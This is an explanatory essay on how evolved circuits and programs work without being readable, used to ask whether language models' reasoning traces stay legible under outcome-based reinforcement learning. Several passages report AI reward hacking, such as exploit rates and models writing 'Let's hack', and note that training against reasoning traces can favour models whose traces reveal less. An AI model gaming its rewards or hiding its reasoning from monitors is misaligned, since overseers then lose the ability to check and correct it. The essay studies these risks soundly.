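# What evolved circuits and programs show about optimization without legibility pressure

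## How a search can succeed without producing anything readable

An evolutionary algorithm finds designs by trial and error. It starts with random candidates, tests each on a task, drops the worse ones, makes altered copies of the better ones, and repeats. Since the 1990s, researchers have used these algorithms to produce electronic circuits, computer programs and small neural networks that steer robots. Many of these designs work, and a few beat the best that engineers knew, but people who take them apart often struggle to explain them. The algorithm's test measures only whether a candidate does its job, so an incomprehensible candidate that works scores as well as a clear one.

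Developers now train language models in a somewhat similar way. For part of the training, they reward a model when its final answer is right, regardless of what it wrote before that answer. Whether the older experiments help predict the results depends on how the two processes work and on what exactly one hopes to be able to read.

### The genetic algorithm

The standard form of evolutionary search is the genetic algorithm. It needs a way of writing each candidate down as a string, the genotype. Miller, Kalganova and colleagues, in *The Genetic Algorithm as a Discovery Engine*, give a conveniently small one. It describes a circuit that adds two binary digits and a carry from the previous column. The whole string has eighteen numbers, and the first four describe one logic gate:

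0 1 0 10

The first three numbers give the sources of the gate's inputs (0 to 2 are the circuit's own inputs, 3 to 6 the gates in order), and the fourth gives the gate's type. Type 10 outputs 1 when its first two inputs differ, so this gate compares the two digits to be added. The next three groups of four numbers describe the remaining gates, and the last two numbers identify the gates that output the carry and the sum. The second gate is in the genotype but has no effect on the result, because no other gate takes an input from it and neither output comes from it.

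A run begins with a population of random genotypes, fifty in this case. The program works out how the circuit each genotype encodes behaves and gives it a score, called its fitness. For an adder, a natural fitness function counts the correct output digits over all eight combinations of inputs. Selection then gives fitter candidates more offspring. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995), in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, recommend ranking the population and giving the top candidate twice the average number of offspring, with the number falling steadily to zero at the bottom.

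Offspring differ from their parents through crossover and mutation. Crossover joins part of one parent's genotype to part of another's, so a descendant can combine lucky changes from two lineages. Mutation alters single entries at random. Thompson and colleagues advise one to five mutations per genotype, since at much higher rates the population scatters and loses its gains. The offspring then go through the same test, and the cycle repeats. Miller and colleagues needed about twenty runs of 2,000 generations to get one working adder of this compact shape.

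This process changes little with what is being evolved. For a circuit, the genotype sets the gates and wires, and each candidate can be tested in simulation or on a real chip. Testing every candidate on real hardware is called intrinsic evolution, and it produced the field's most famous artefact, a chip that tells two audio tones apart. In genetic programming, the genotype is a computer program, crossover swaps parts between two programs, and fitness comes from running the result on test cases. For a neural network, the genotype usually lists the connection strengths, and fitness is how well a robot or simulated agent behaves when the network controls it.

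### How engineers make things readable without trying

Thompson and colleagues name "divide and conquer" as the main method that makes design manageable for people. An engineer splits a problem into parts that interact as little as possible, because otherwise the parts can't be worked on separately. Digital electronics uses a similar simplification, in which the designer treats transistors as switches that are either on or off. The designer must then add a clock or some other coordination so that the transistors' behaviour between those two states never affects the result. Intrinsic evolution needs neither simplification, since it works from the measured behaviour of the whole circuit.

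The difference is easiest to see in a circuit that multiplies two numbers between 0 and 3. Each number has two binary digits, and the product has up to four. An engineer will base the circuit on long multiplication. Four gates multiply each digit of one number by each digit of the other, and further gates add up the columns and pass on the carry. The smallest version of this design has seven gates. Each gate has a job that can be named, and a reader can check the circuit column by column.

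Miller and colleagues set evolution the same task a thousand times, with 50,000 generations per run. They got 992 correct circuits, of which 139 needed only seven gates. These 139 use as few gates as the engineer's circuit, but they do not follow the columns of long multiplication. In two of the three that the researchers print, the lowest digit of the product helps to produce the third digit, although the two are unrelated in long multiplication. This works because the third digit is 1 exactly when both high digits of the inputs are 1 and the low digits are not both 1, and the lowest digit of the product shows whether the low digits are both 1. One can confirm this for numbers up to 3 by going through the cases, but it does not show how to build a larger multiplier.

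The engineer who copied long multiplication produced something readable without trying to, because people can only assemble what they can think through in pieces. This is an example of *legibility pressure*, which is anything in a search or training process that favours results people can read or follow, whether or not anyone intends it. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, the classic argument for how to divide up software, Parnas (1972) lists being able to study a system "one module at a time" among the expected benefits of modules. Parnas also points out that the version of a program that runs need not be the version that people read, since two programs with quite different divisions into modules could be identical once assembled for the machine.

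A search without legibility pressure can still produce a readable design. When Miller and colleagues evolved a circuit to add two-digit binary numbers, their best result was two copies of the one-digit adder, one passing its carry to the other, which is how engineers have long built adders. By contrast, *Principles in the Evolutionary Design of Digital Circuits*, by Miller, Job and Vassilev, reports evolved three-digit multipliers that use 20 percent fewer gates than the most efficient conventional design known at the time. Readable designs were available to the search in both tasks. It produced one for the adder, where that design was also compact, but not for the multiplier, where a smaller circuit worked.

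### From human text to rewarded answers

A language model is a large neural network that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. In pretraining, developers run the network over a vast amount of mostly human writing and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that define it, to make the actual next tokens more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full training process for one family of models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The next stage, midtraining, used another 100 billion, with more mathematics and code and some worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. For recent coding models, midtraining uses hundreds of billions of tokens, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026). The Olmo team then trained its reasoning model on sample responses and on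 pairs of better and worse responses, and only after that on rewards.

This last stage is reinforcement learning, which is called outcome-based when the reward depends only on the final result. The model receives a problem and writes several attempts. A verifier, usually a simple program, then checks the result of each attempt. For mathematics, it compares the answer with a reference answer, and for code, it runs the tests. The update makes the model more likely to produce the text of above-average attempts and less likely to produce the text of below-average ones. Most of that text is the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. The update applies to the whole attempt, even though only the answer earns the reward.

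*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a nearly pure case of optimization without pressure for legibility. Its model R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for placing its reasoning between prescribed markers, but not for the content of that reasoning. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The reasoning grew longer, but it was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the successor, R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on examples of conversational reasoning, then added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance.

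Many recipes include a further term, the KL penalty, which charges the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of the starting model, the one with which reinforcement learning begins. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the quantity that training maximises as

E[r(x)] − β · KL(π, π₀)

where r(x) is the reward for a text x, π the model in training, π₀ the starting model, KL a measure of how far the two sets of probabilities lie apart, and β the price of departure. The best possible model under this rule gives each text a probability proportional to π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β). The starting model thus acts as a prior, a set of initial expectations that the reward revises. Suppose that the starting model finds one text a thousand times less probable than another. The rarer text then needs about 7β more reward to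 draw level.

Since the starting model writes like its human sources, the penalty is an unintended form of legibility pressure. In practice it can be very weak. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, at which an extra reward of 0.007 would offset that thousandfold handicap in the idealised formula. It also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. Ettinger and colleagues left the penalty out, which they describe as common practice.

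Scoring by outcome can also lead to reward hacking, which is easy to confuse with illegibility. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the intended task. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, first defined it formally as a case where optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They proved that, if all randomised behaviour is allowed, hacking in their sense can be ruled out only when the stand-in or the true reward is constant, and a constant reward gives nothing to optimise. For agents that run code and edit files, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines reward hacking more simply as exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites exploit rates on one such benchmark of 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent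 for R1-Zero, which has the same pretrained base.

The odd multipliers multiply correctly, so they are not hacks. A hack can also be readable. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models about to exploit a flaw often write openly that they will, in phrases such as "Let's hack".

### Mechanism, product and trace

The mechanism, the product and the trace can each be legible or not. The mechanism is the inner workings. The product is what is delivered, such as a circuit diagram, the text of a program or an answer. The trace is the written reasoning produced along the way.

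| | Mechanism | Product | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved circuit | signals and their timing in the gates | circuit diagram or chip configuration | none |
| Evolved program | the computation as it runs | program text | none |
| Evolved neural controller | activity in a small network | list of connection strengths | none |
| Language model | activity in a network with billions of parameters | answer, proof or program | chain of thought |

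An evolved circuit has no reasoning trace. The experimenter can keep a log of every ancestor and its score, which helps in analysis, but the log only records which changes survived, because there were no reasons behind the changes to record. A language model does produce a trace, which starts out in human language, although nobody can read the model's mechanism off its parameters, even before reinforcement learning begins. The trace and the final answer can also differ in legibility. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mix nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning and then give a coherent answer.

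Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought under outcome-based training to the network's internal activity, since both change only through their contribution to a rewarded answer. On that view, the chain of thought should be as free to become strange as the wiring of an evolved multiplier. They also give two reasons why it might not. On hard enough problems, a model with the usual architecture has to use the written text as working memory, so the text cannot disappear. Pretraining also leaves a strong tendency to use words as people do. The first reason guarantees only that the text carries information the model uses, perhaps in its own code. Readability therefore depends on how long the tendency from pretraining lasts when the reward does not require it.

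Training can also put pressure on the reasoning trace when no one scores it on purpose. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to please readers may change the reasoning too. Developers may also read the traces, fix the tests that the model was exploiting and train again, which over several rounds favours models whose traces reveal less. This changes the traces without making them more honest. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for accidentally letting training act directly on the chain of thought, and warns that later models could inherit the distortion if they learn from such traces. Deliberate work on readability seems to be rarer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the differences in legibility between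 current models largely to side effects of how developers train them.

### What would count as evidence

Evolved systems can work without being readable, and the same may be true of the reasoning traces of trained language models. This expectation would gain support if models that start out readable and are trained on outcomes alone wrote reasoning that people found harder and harder to follow, while their scores held or rose. The support would be stronger if removing the strange passages led to worse answers, which would suggest that the passages contribute to the result. A gradual change in which words a model uses, and what it uses them for, is called semantic drift.

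Reasoning that stayed readable through long training, without direct or indirect pressure to do so, would count against the expectation. So would a demonstration that outcome rewards alone favour clear reasoning. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly supports this second possibility with a theorem. If a model cannot tell the outcome before it starts to write, training makes it accurate, and the outcome depends closely on whether the individual steps are correct, then its written reasoning must contain information about those steps. The guarantee does not apply where the model can guess the outcome from the input. Even where it does apply, it guarantees only that the information is present, and a private notation could carry that information as well as English does.

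Released models are hard to use as evidence because outsiders seldom know what pressure was applied to their reasoning traces. In the discussion around *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one side argues that the plain English reasoning of Anthropic's models suggests semantic drift is not the default. The other side replies that Anthropic has clearly applied optimisation pressure to that reasoning. If so, we should expect it to be readable, just as we would expect the engineer's multiplier to be.

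## Evolved circuits taken apart on the bench

An evolved circuit, unlike a released language model, is often selected by a single published formula, and it may be small enough to take apart. The classic case is the chip that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s to tell two audio tones apart. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the experiment and what the first dissection found.

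### A circuit without a clock

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuitry a user can change by writing to its memory. His chip, the Xilinx XC6216, has a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each cell exchanges signals with its four neighbours and contains a function unit, which computes a simple logical function of two or three incoming signals. The cell sends each neighbour either the result of its function unit or a signal passed on from another neighbour. Thompson used only a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, with one input and one output in fixed places. Each cell takes 18 bits to set up, so the genotype was a string of 1,800 bits. No setting can damage the chip, so the program could try any string without checking it first.

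The task was to distinguish a tone of 1 kHz (1,000 cycles per second) from one of 10 kHz. Both tones were square waves, which jump between a high and a low voltage. The output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock can do this easily by timing the input, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell reacts within a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while one cycle of the input lasts a tenth of a millisecond or a full millisecond, tens or hundreds of thousands of times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

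The population had 50 genotypes. The best one went into the next generation unchanged, and the program bred the other 49 by rank selection, crossover and an average of 2.7 mutations each. To score a genotype, the computer loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order. An integrator, a device that adds up a voltage over time, gave a reading iₜ for each tone t. The fitness was

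fitness = 1/10 · | k₁ · Σ iₜ (over the 1 kHz tones) − k₂ · Σ iₜ (over the 10 kHz tones) |

where k₁ is about 1/30,731 and k₂ about 1/30,528. The formula rewards a large difference between the average output voltages for the two tones, and nothing else. Because of the absolute value, it does not matter which tone gets the high voltage.

Under this formula, a circuit that copies its input to its output should score zero, since a square wave spends half its time at the high voltage whatever its frequency. But frequency slightly affected the measurement, so with both constants set to 1 these circuits scored above zero, and the search could not get past them. Thompson chose the two constants to cancel this effect. Earlier experiments had failed because their test registered only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, so small improvements did not raise the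 score.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | constant 5 volts for both tones |
| 220 | roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | mostly high for 1 kHz, still roughly a copy for 10 kHz |
| 1,100 | almost steady 5 volts for 1 kHz |
| 1,400 | mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | low for 1 kHz, high for 10 kHz with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | correct except for rare spikes |
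| 4,100 | correct |

Thompson writes that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". Each cell is an amplifier made of a few transistors. The cells act as clean logic gates only if feedback is confined to set moments, and the experiment did not enforce this. By generation 2,800, the high and low outputs had swapped, which did not lower the fitness score.

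The run continued to generation 5,000 without further visible change. It tested about 250,000 circuits at five seconds each, which took two to three weeks. Thompson was busy with another project meanwhile and reports that the experiment "consumed no human time".

### Thirty-two cells, some of them unconnected

The final circuit has many feedback paths and no apparent modules, which did not surprise Thompson because nothing in the genotype favoured modules. To find the parts that mattered, he first traced every route by which a signal could reach the output. Only about half of the cells and wires lay on such a route.

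A program then narrowed the circuit down further by clamping the output of a randomly chosen cell's function unit to a constant 0 or 1 and retesting the circuit. If the score fell, the program removed the clamp. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another cell. Some cells in the top left corner each had too little effect for the automatic test to detect, but clamping them all together did noticeable harm. Thompson tested these cells by watching an oscilloscope, which displays voltages over time, for several minutes per test. In the end, 32 cells remained that could not all be held constant without affecting the circuit's behaviour.

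This number may seem surprisingly low, since the fitness formula did not reward small circuits. Thompson suggests that small circuits had an indirect advantage, because algorithms of this kind tend to favour circuits that mutations seldom harm, and a circuit that relies on fewer cells has fewer places where a mutation can harm it.

Some of the 32 cells were not on any route to the output. Clamping one of these cells in the top left corner caused only stray pulses or a slight delay when the tone changed. Clamping the function unit of another in the bottom right corner severely disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell used that unit's result. Two working signals did pass through that cell. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

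Popular versions of the story exaggerate this finding. Thompson reports a severe effect for only one cell, but in a version quoted in a reader's comment under Hackaday's *On Not Designing Circuits with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2012), five cells had no path to the output, and disabling any one of them left the chip unable to tell the tones apart.

### What the second dissection explained

In 1999, Thompson and Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, published a much deeper analysis. A circuit with feedback can work normally for a long time and then suddenly switch to a different kind of behaviour, perhaps permanently. Five-second tests cannot rule this out, so Thompson and Layzell wanted to know whether analysis could.

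They began by treating every cell as if it were an ordinary logic gate and drawing the circuit as a logic diagram. The diagram contained feedback loops without a clock, so it could not be a complete description, but it did explain what happens while the input is high. In many of the gates, one input can determine the output alone, as a 0 does at an AND gate. A high input sets off a cascade of such gates, which breaks every loop in two of the circuit's three parts, A and B. Both parts stop changing within 20 nanoseconds. Part C, a loop that holds the circuit's output, also stays constant.

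The circuit is therefore inactive during the high half of each cycle, which lasts 500 microseconds for the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz tone. Within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, the output settles on the value that matches the length of the pulse that just ended. Somehow the pulse's length affects the circuit even though nothing seems to happen in it during the pulse. This also works for a single pulse, although during evolution the circuit was tested only on continuous tones.

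Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. Power consumption fell to its idle level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. This sometimes disturbed or destroyed the circuit's behaviour, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was working, and none changed during the pulse. In case the circuit was producing pulses too short to see from outside, they built a detector from two of the chip's own cells, but it found none.

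They then tried to reproduce the circuit by other means. A computer simulation never distinguished the tones, however they varied the delays and the parasitic capacitances (the unintended capacity of wires and transistors to store small amounts of charge). A copy built from separate chips, with similar relative delays, also failed. The logic diagram evidently left out something about this kind of chip. Backpropagation computes its corrections from a mathematical model of the system, so it could not have used an effect missing from that model.

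Thompson and Layzell learned more from the circuit's ancestors. In the first one that responded to the input frequency at all, the output oscillated after each pulse at one of two speeds, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower speed. The two circuits have identical logic diagrams, so no one could tell from the diagrams alone which one responded to frequency. The mutations between them had changed only details such as where a cell got an input that its function ignored.

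Similar oscillations occur in part A of the final circuit. When the input falls, A begins to oscillate in a way that depends on the length of the pulse, and B and C use the first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation to produce a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood B and C well enough to simulate them. They could also explain the unconnected cells, which all lie on or next to the signal path from A to B and C, where small delays matter. Changing those delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

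The researchers could not explain how the length of the pulse sets the starting state of A. They ruled out hidden circuit activity, gradual self-heating, and metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1. Their best guess was that some unknown parasitic capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

They could still conclude that long-term misbehaviour was highly unlikely. Every high half-cycle returns the whole circuit to the same stable logic state, so irregularities cannot build up from one cycle to the next. A specific assurance can therefore require much less than a full explanation. Getting that assurance here also took luck, since the fitness formula did not require a circuit that resets itself.

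### How narrow the working conditions were

Retellings also tend to exaggerate the circuit's fragility. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, reports that the circuit worked only in the laboratory's temperature conditions and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of one chip. Both claims have a basis in the original work but omit how much variation the circuit tolerated.

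The chip's temperature had varied during evolution by about five degrees either side of 31 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. It also tolerated variation in the input frequency, giving a steady high output above 4.5 kHz and a steady low one below 1.6 kHz. To test it outside the temperature range, Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. Heat and cold shifted the frequencies at which the output changed. At 43 °C, the output for the 10 kHz tone was wrong for a small fraction of the time, and at 23.5 °C the same happened with the 1 kHz tone. The circuit's working range is narrow by commercial standards. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, puts the usual range at about 60 degrees in either direction.

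Layzell also writes that the circuit "failed to work" on another chip or another area of the same chip, so the stronger version of the story was already circulating at Sussex. But Thompson reported that the best circuit lost only about 7 percent of its fitness in a completely different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 percent of perfect fitness there, and after 100 more generations, a fiftieth of the original run, performance was perfect again. Thompson and Layzell later reported that the circuit performed worse on a different chip of the same type but did not fail completely.

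The disagreement may partly be about what counts as working, since an engineer could reasonably reject a detector whose output occasionally flickers. The measurements show that the circuit had adapted to its surroundings, that moving it did limited damage, and that further evolution could quickly repair the damage. They also led Thompson to propose testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures.

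### Oscillators, an oscilloscope and a radio

An FPGA is hard to study because a probe can't reach its inner parts. Layzell therefore built the Evolvable Motherboard, which has about 1,500 electronic switches that connect plug-in components in any combination. One of the first tasks was to evolve a two-transistor NOT gate, which gives a high output for a low input and a low output for a high input.

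One of the resulting circuits worked almost perfectly until Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope. The circuit had no connection to the board's 0-volt line, so it should not have worked at all, but current was reaching 0 volts through the oscilloscope. This explained most of what was mysterious about a very strange design, and a later simulation confirmed it by working with an ordinary resistance in place of the oscilloscope. The circuit did not depend on its particular transistors, since it scored almost the same with replacements.

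The next circuits were harder to explain. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes how Layzell evolved oscillators, circuits that generate a regular signal, from ten transistors. Oscillators normally get their timing from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, but this experiment supplied no capacitors. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, with a frequency within 1 percent of the 25 kHz target.

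Layzell could not establish exactly how these oscillators worked. When he swapped the transistors for nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30 percent. A simulation that included all the parasitic capacitance he expected did not oscillate. Bird and Layzell suspect that the board's switches play an important part. The switches are small semiconductor devices, and a probe can reach only their connections, so nobody could measure what happened inside them, even though the board was built for easy measurement.

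Some other circuits in this experiment scored well without oscillating stably at all. The reason lies in the fitness function, which for frequencies above 60 Hz was

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output and f is its frequency, both averaged over 20 samples taken within two milliseconds. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest sampled frequencies, so their ratio rewards a steady signal, and k is a constant. At 60 Hz or below, the score depended only on a. Layzell set this limit so that the 50 Hz hum of the British mains would not count as oscillation.

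The first term, a, was meant to get the search started. Transistors oscillate only under precise conditions, which random circuits hardly ever meet, and preliminary runs that rewarded only proper oscillation confirmed this difficulty. Layzell therefore rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise, so a circuit could gain fitness by amplifying any signal it picked up. Nearby computers emitted radio waves that were steady enough over two milliseconds to score well on the second term too, and some circuits in effect became radio receivers. The copper tracks of the circuit board served as the aerial, and an open switch with a very high resistance kept the faint signal from draining away. In many of these circuits, the output voltage rose when someone held a hand nearby.

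The radio is a case of reward hacking, yet it is easier to explain than the oscillators, which did exactly what Layzell wanted. Someone who judged the circuits only by how hard they were to understand would have suspected the oscillators instead of the radio. But an oscilloscope showed at once that the radio's output was weak and its frequency unstable.

Some of the experiment's oscillators stopped working when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Bird and Layzell report that when Layzell reloaded one of these circuits, it worked whether the iron was on or off, and failed only if he set the switches in a different order from the original one. The circuit seems to have depended on a starting condition, such as a stored charge, that only the original loading sequence produced. Disconnecting the iron caused a tiny disturbance in the voltage supply, which presumably upset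 that condition.

### Repeating the experiments on other chips

Similar effects have turned up outside Sussex. *Evolution in Materio*, by Harding, Miller and Rietman, reviews oscillators that Huelsbergen and colleagues evolved on an FPGA in the late 1990s. The output was a saw-tooth wave instead of the square wave expected from such a chip. It ran mostly between 1.5 and 3.8 volts, roughly the range between a clear logical 0 and a clear logical 1. The same circuit had a slightly different frequency on another chip.

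Further work became difficult because Xilinx stopped making the XC6200 series, which had a public configuration format, and later manufacturers kept their formats secret. According to Hackaday's *Yo Dawg, I Heard You Like FPGAs* (2019), a group of Cornell students worked around this by programming a modern FPGA to emulate the old Xilinx chip. But an emulation copies only the chip's logic, and the 1999 simulation suggests that logic alone would not make Thompson's circuit work.

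Independent programmers eventually worked out the configuration format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used the chip to evolve circuits of 96 cells without a clock. The first task was to produce an output that swings as widely as possible. The second, a version of an earlier experiment by Thompson, was to oscillate at a set number of pulses per second. They had not yet evolved a tone discriminator.

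Their oscillator also fits its test closely. The test counted how often the voltage rose past a threshold in one second, and the fitness was 1/|f − n|, where f is the target and n the count. The formula does not require the rises to be evenly spaced. The best circuit's output stayed high except for dips at irregular intervals. The count was right during evolution but later varied by as much as 100 per second.

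Whitley and colleagues then loaded this circuit onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third oscillated at around 30 kHz, a completely different frequency. For comparison, they had built a simple oscillator by hand from a ring of cells that pass a signal along. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz across four chips, a spread of about 6 percent. The chips therefore differ in speed by a few percent, and this was enough to make the evolved circuit fail completely on two of them. At 62 °C, the evolved circuit's frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero, and normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. The circuit's dependence on one chip was much stronger than Thompson had measured, though it was unstable even on the chip where it had evolved.

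A year later, Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022) repeated the tone experiment on an iCE40 chip. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* presents the tone discriminator they evolved and a method that allows over 130 times more reconfigurations per second than previous approaches. Evolving a tone discriminator therefore does not depend on the obsolete chip Thompson used. Finding out whether the new circuit keeps time in the same way as his would take another dissection like that of 1999.

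### How much a few circuits can prove

Thompson's two ancestors with identical diagrams show that the full diagram of a working circuit is not always enough to explain why it works, even in principle. The same experiments show that selection for behaviour alone can unintentionally make a circuit depend on its temperature, its particular chip or the equipment on the bench.

It is much harder to say how often this happens. Thompson and Layzell chose their circuit because it was probably the most bizarre that anyone had reported, so it doesn't show what a typical evolved circuit is like. For the oscillators, we know how many runs succeeded, but not what share of the successful circuits an expert could have explained with enough time. Whether an attempt at explanation fails also depends on the people and instruments involved. Two researchers could not find the timing effect in 1999, but others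 might have.

The tasks may have contributed as much to the strangeness of the circuits as the search did. Thompson withheld the clock and Layzell the capacitors, so every ordinary way of keeping time was unavailable. A human engineer who solved the same tasks would probably also have needed unusual methods, and might have produced something equally hard to analyse. The right comparison is between evolved and human designs for the same task with the same parts, which was not made in any of these experiments.

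An earlier circuit of Thompson's helps separate the effects of the task from those of the physical chip. According to Layzell, Thompson had evolved a 4 kHz oscillator from 100 logic gates, again without a clock or capacitors, but in a computer simulation. The signal had to be about as slow, relative to the gates, as the tones in the later experiment. Analysis showed that two parts of the circuit oscillated very fast at almost the same frequency, and the slow signal was the beat between them, like the throbbing of two musical notes slightly out of tune. Thompson and Layzell later looked for beats in the tone discriminator and ruled them out. The simulated circuit was just as unconventional, but it could use only effects included in the program, and an analyst can inspect any signal in a simulation.

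### Designs evolved in simulation

NASA used this advantage for Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites launched on 22 March 2006. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes how engineers designed the communication antennas with two evolutionary algorithms, one that evolved a branching set of construction steps and one that evolved a list of numbers. Hornby, Lohn and Linden report that the best antenna from each algorithm outperformed the one the mission's antenna contractor had designed by hand.

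NASA then changed the mission's requirements. The engineers adjusted little more than the fitness functions, and within a month, according to Tech Briefs, they had designed two new antennas and built and tested prototypes. One of the new designs flew on the mission, becoming the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

The antennas are made of irregularly bent wire, and it is hard to say why any one bend is where it is, but anyone with the shape can calculate what the antenna will do. Hornby, Globus and colleagues (2006) found good agreement between laboratory measurements and simulation, whereas Layzell's oscillators did not run when simulated. Evolution in simulation puts a limited legibility pressure on the mechanism, because a candidate can score only through effects that people understood well enough to program. It does not make the shape easier to understand. Hornby and colleagues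 also state that the method needs a simulator that is fast, accurate and capable enough for the task.

More recently, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University has designed radio chips in a related way. A neural network trained on electromagnetic simulations predicts how a pattern of metal on the chip will handle a signal, and a search uses these predictions to find patterns that meet a specification. Many of the patterns look random. Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand the designs, although the designs can perform better than conventional ones. They still work by ordinary electromagnetism, and an engineer can check a finished pattern in a standard simulator without knowing why it has that shape.

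## Evolved programs: what many runs show about size, dead code and readability

An evolved computer program does not depend on stray physical effects. Anyone can run it again, stop it at any step and print every value it has computed. Runs also take little computing time, so researchers can study evolved programs by the thousand, while Thompson and Layzell had a handful of circuits. Evolved programs are still usually hard to read, but unlike the chip, they are hard to understand mainly because most of their text does nothing.

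### A formula and its padding

In the most common form of genetic programming, the genotype is an expression tree. Each node is an operation, an input or a constant, and each operation works on the results of the nodes directly below it. Suppose that the task is to find a formula for y = x² + x from a list of sample points, and that the score is the total error over those points. One perfect answer is

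(x · x) + x

which has five nodes: an addition, a multiplication and three copies of x. Another is

((x · x) + x) + (x − x) · (x · (x + 3))

The longer program has fifteen nodes, but its second half adds nothing because x − x is always 0, so both programs get the same score. Any other formula could replace x · (x + 3) without changing the result. Researchers call such inert code an intron, a term they borrowed from genetics.

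The padding starts to matter when the program reproduces. Crossover picks a node at random, cuts out that node and everything below it, and inserts a piece of another program. Nearly every cut damages the short formula, but five of the fifteen possible cuts to the long one are harmless. If the idle part had 85 nodes instead of five, 85 of 95 cuts would be harmless.

*A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) defines bloat as "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness". Typically, the average program size hardly changes for a number of generations and then grows rapidly.

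### Competing explanations of bloat

The oldest explanation, used in the example, is that padding protects working code from crossover, so padded programs have more offspring that still work. *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025) still describes this as one of the prominent theories.

William Langdon and Riccardo Poli proposed an explanation that does not depend on shielding. Above a certain length, the share of programs that behave in a given way hardly changes with length. Poli and colleagues show this for trees of NAND gates computing each of the 256 functions of three binary inputs. Because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with length, most programs with any given score are long. Once a search stops finding improvements, it drifts among equally good programs and ends up among the long ones.

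Terry Soule and James Foster focused instead on the risk of removing code. Inert code tends to sit low in the tree, in small subtrees, so a harmless cut usually removes little. The inserted piece, however, can be any size. On average, surviving offspring therefore gain more code than they lose.

All these explanations involve selection, which fits an early finding by Walter Tackett. As Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024) recount in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, Tackett saw no bloat when the search ignored fitness, and otherwise saw growth in proportion to the strength of selection. An equation that Poli and McPhee (2008) develop in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming* makes the point exact. If crossover treats both parents alike, the expected average size in the next generation is

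E[μ(t+1)] = Σ ℓ · p(ℓ, t)

where ℓ is a program size and p(ℓ, t) is the probability that selection picks a program of that size in generation t. Crossover does not appear in the formula, because on average it adds as much code as it removes. A population can therefore grow only if selection picks large programs more often than their share of the population.

Selection can increase average program size even without any inert code. Stephen Dignum and Poli showed that repeated crossover produces a great many tiny programs, which cannot solve most practical tasks. Selection discards them, so the average size rises.

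Sean Luke (2000), in *Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns*, tested the role of inert code directly by keeping one kind of it from spreading, and the trees grew more, not less. Luke (2003), in *Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming*, instead ties growth to the depth at which crossover or mutation occurs. A change far from the root removes only a small subtree, and the offspring is more likely to survive it. This explanation resembles Soule and Foster's argument, but it does not require the removed code to be inert.

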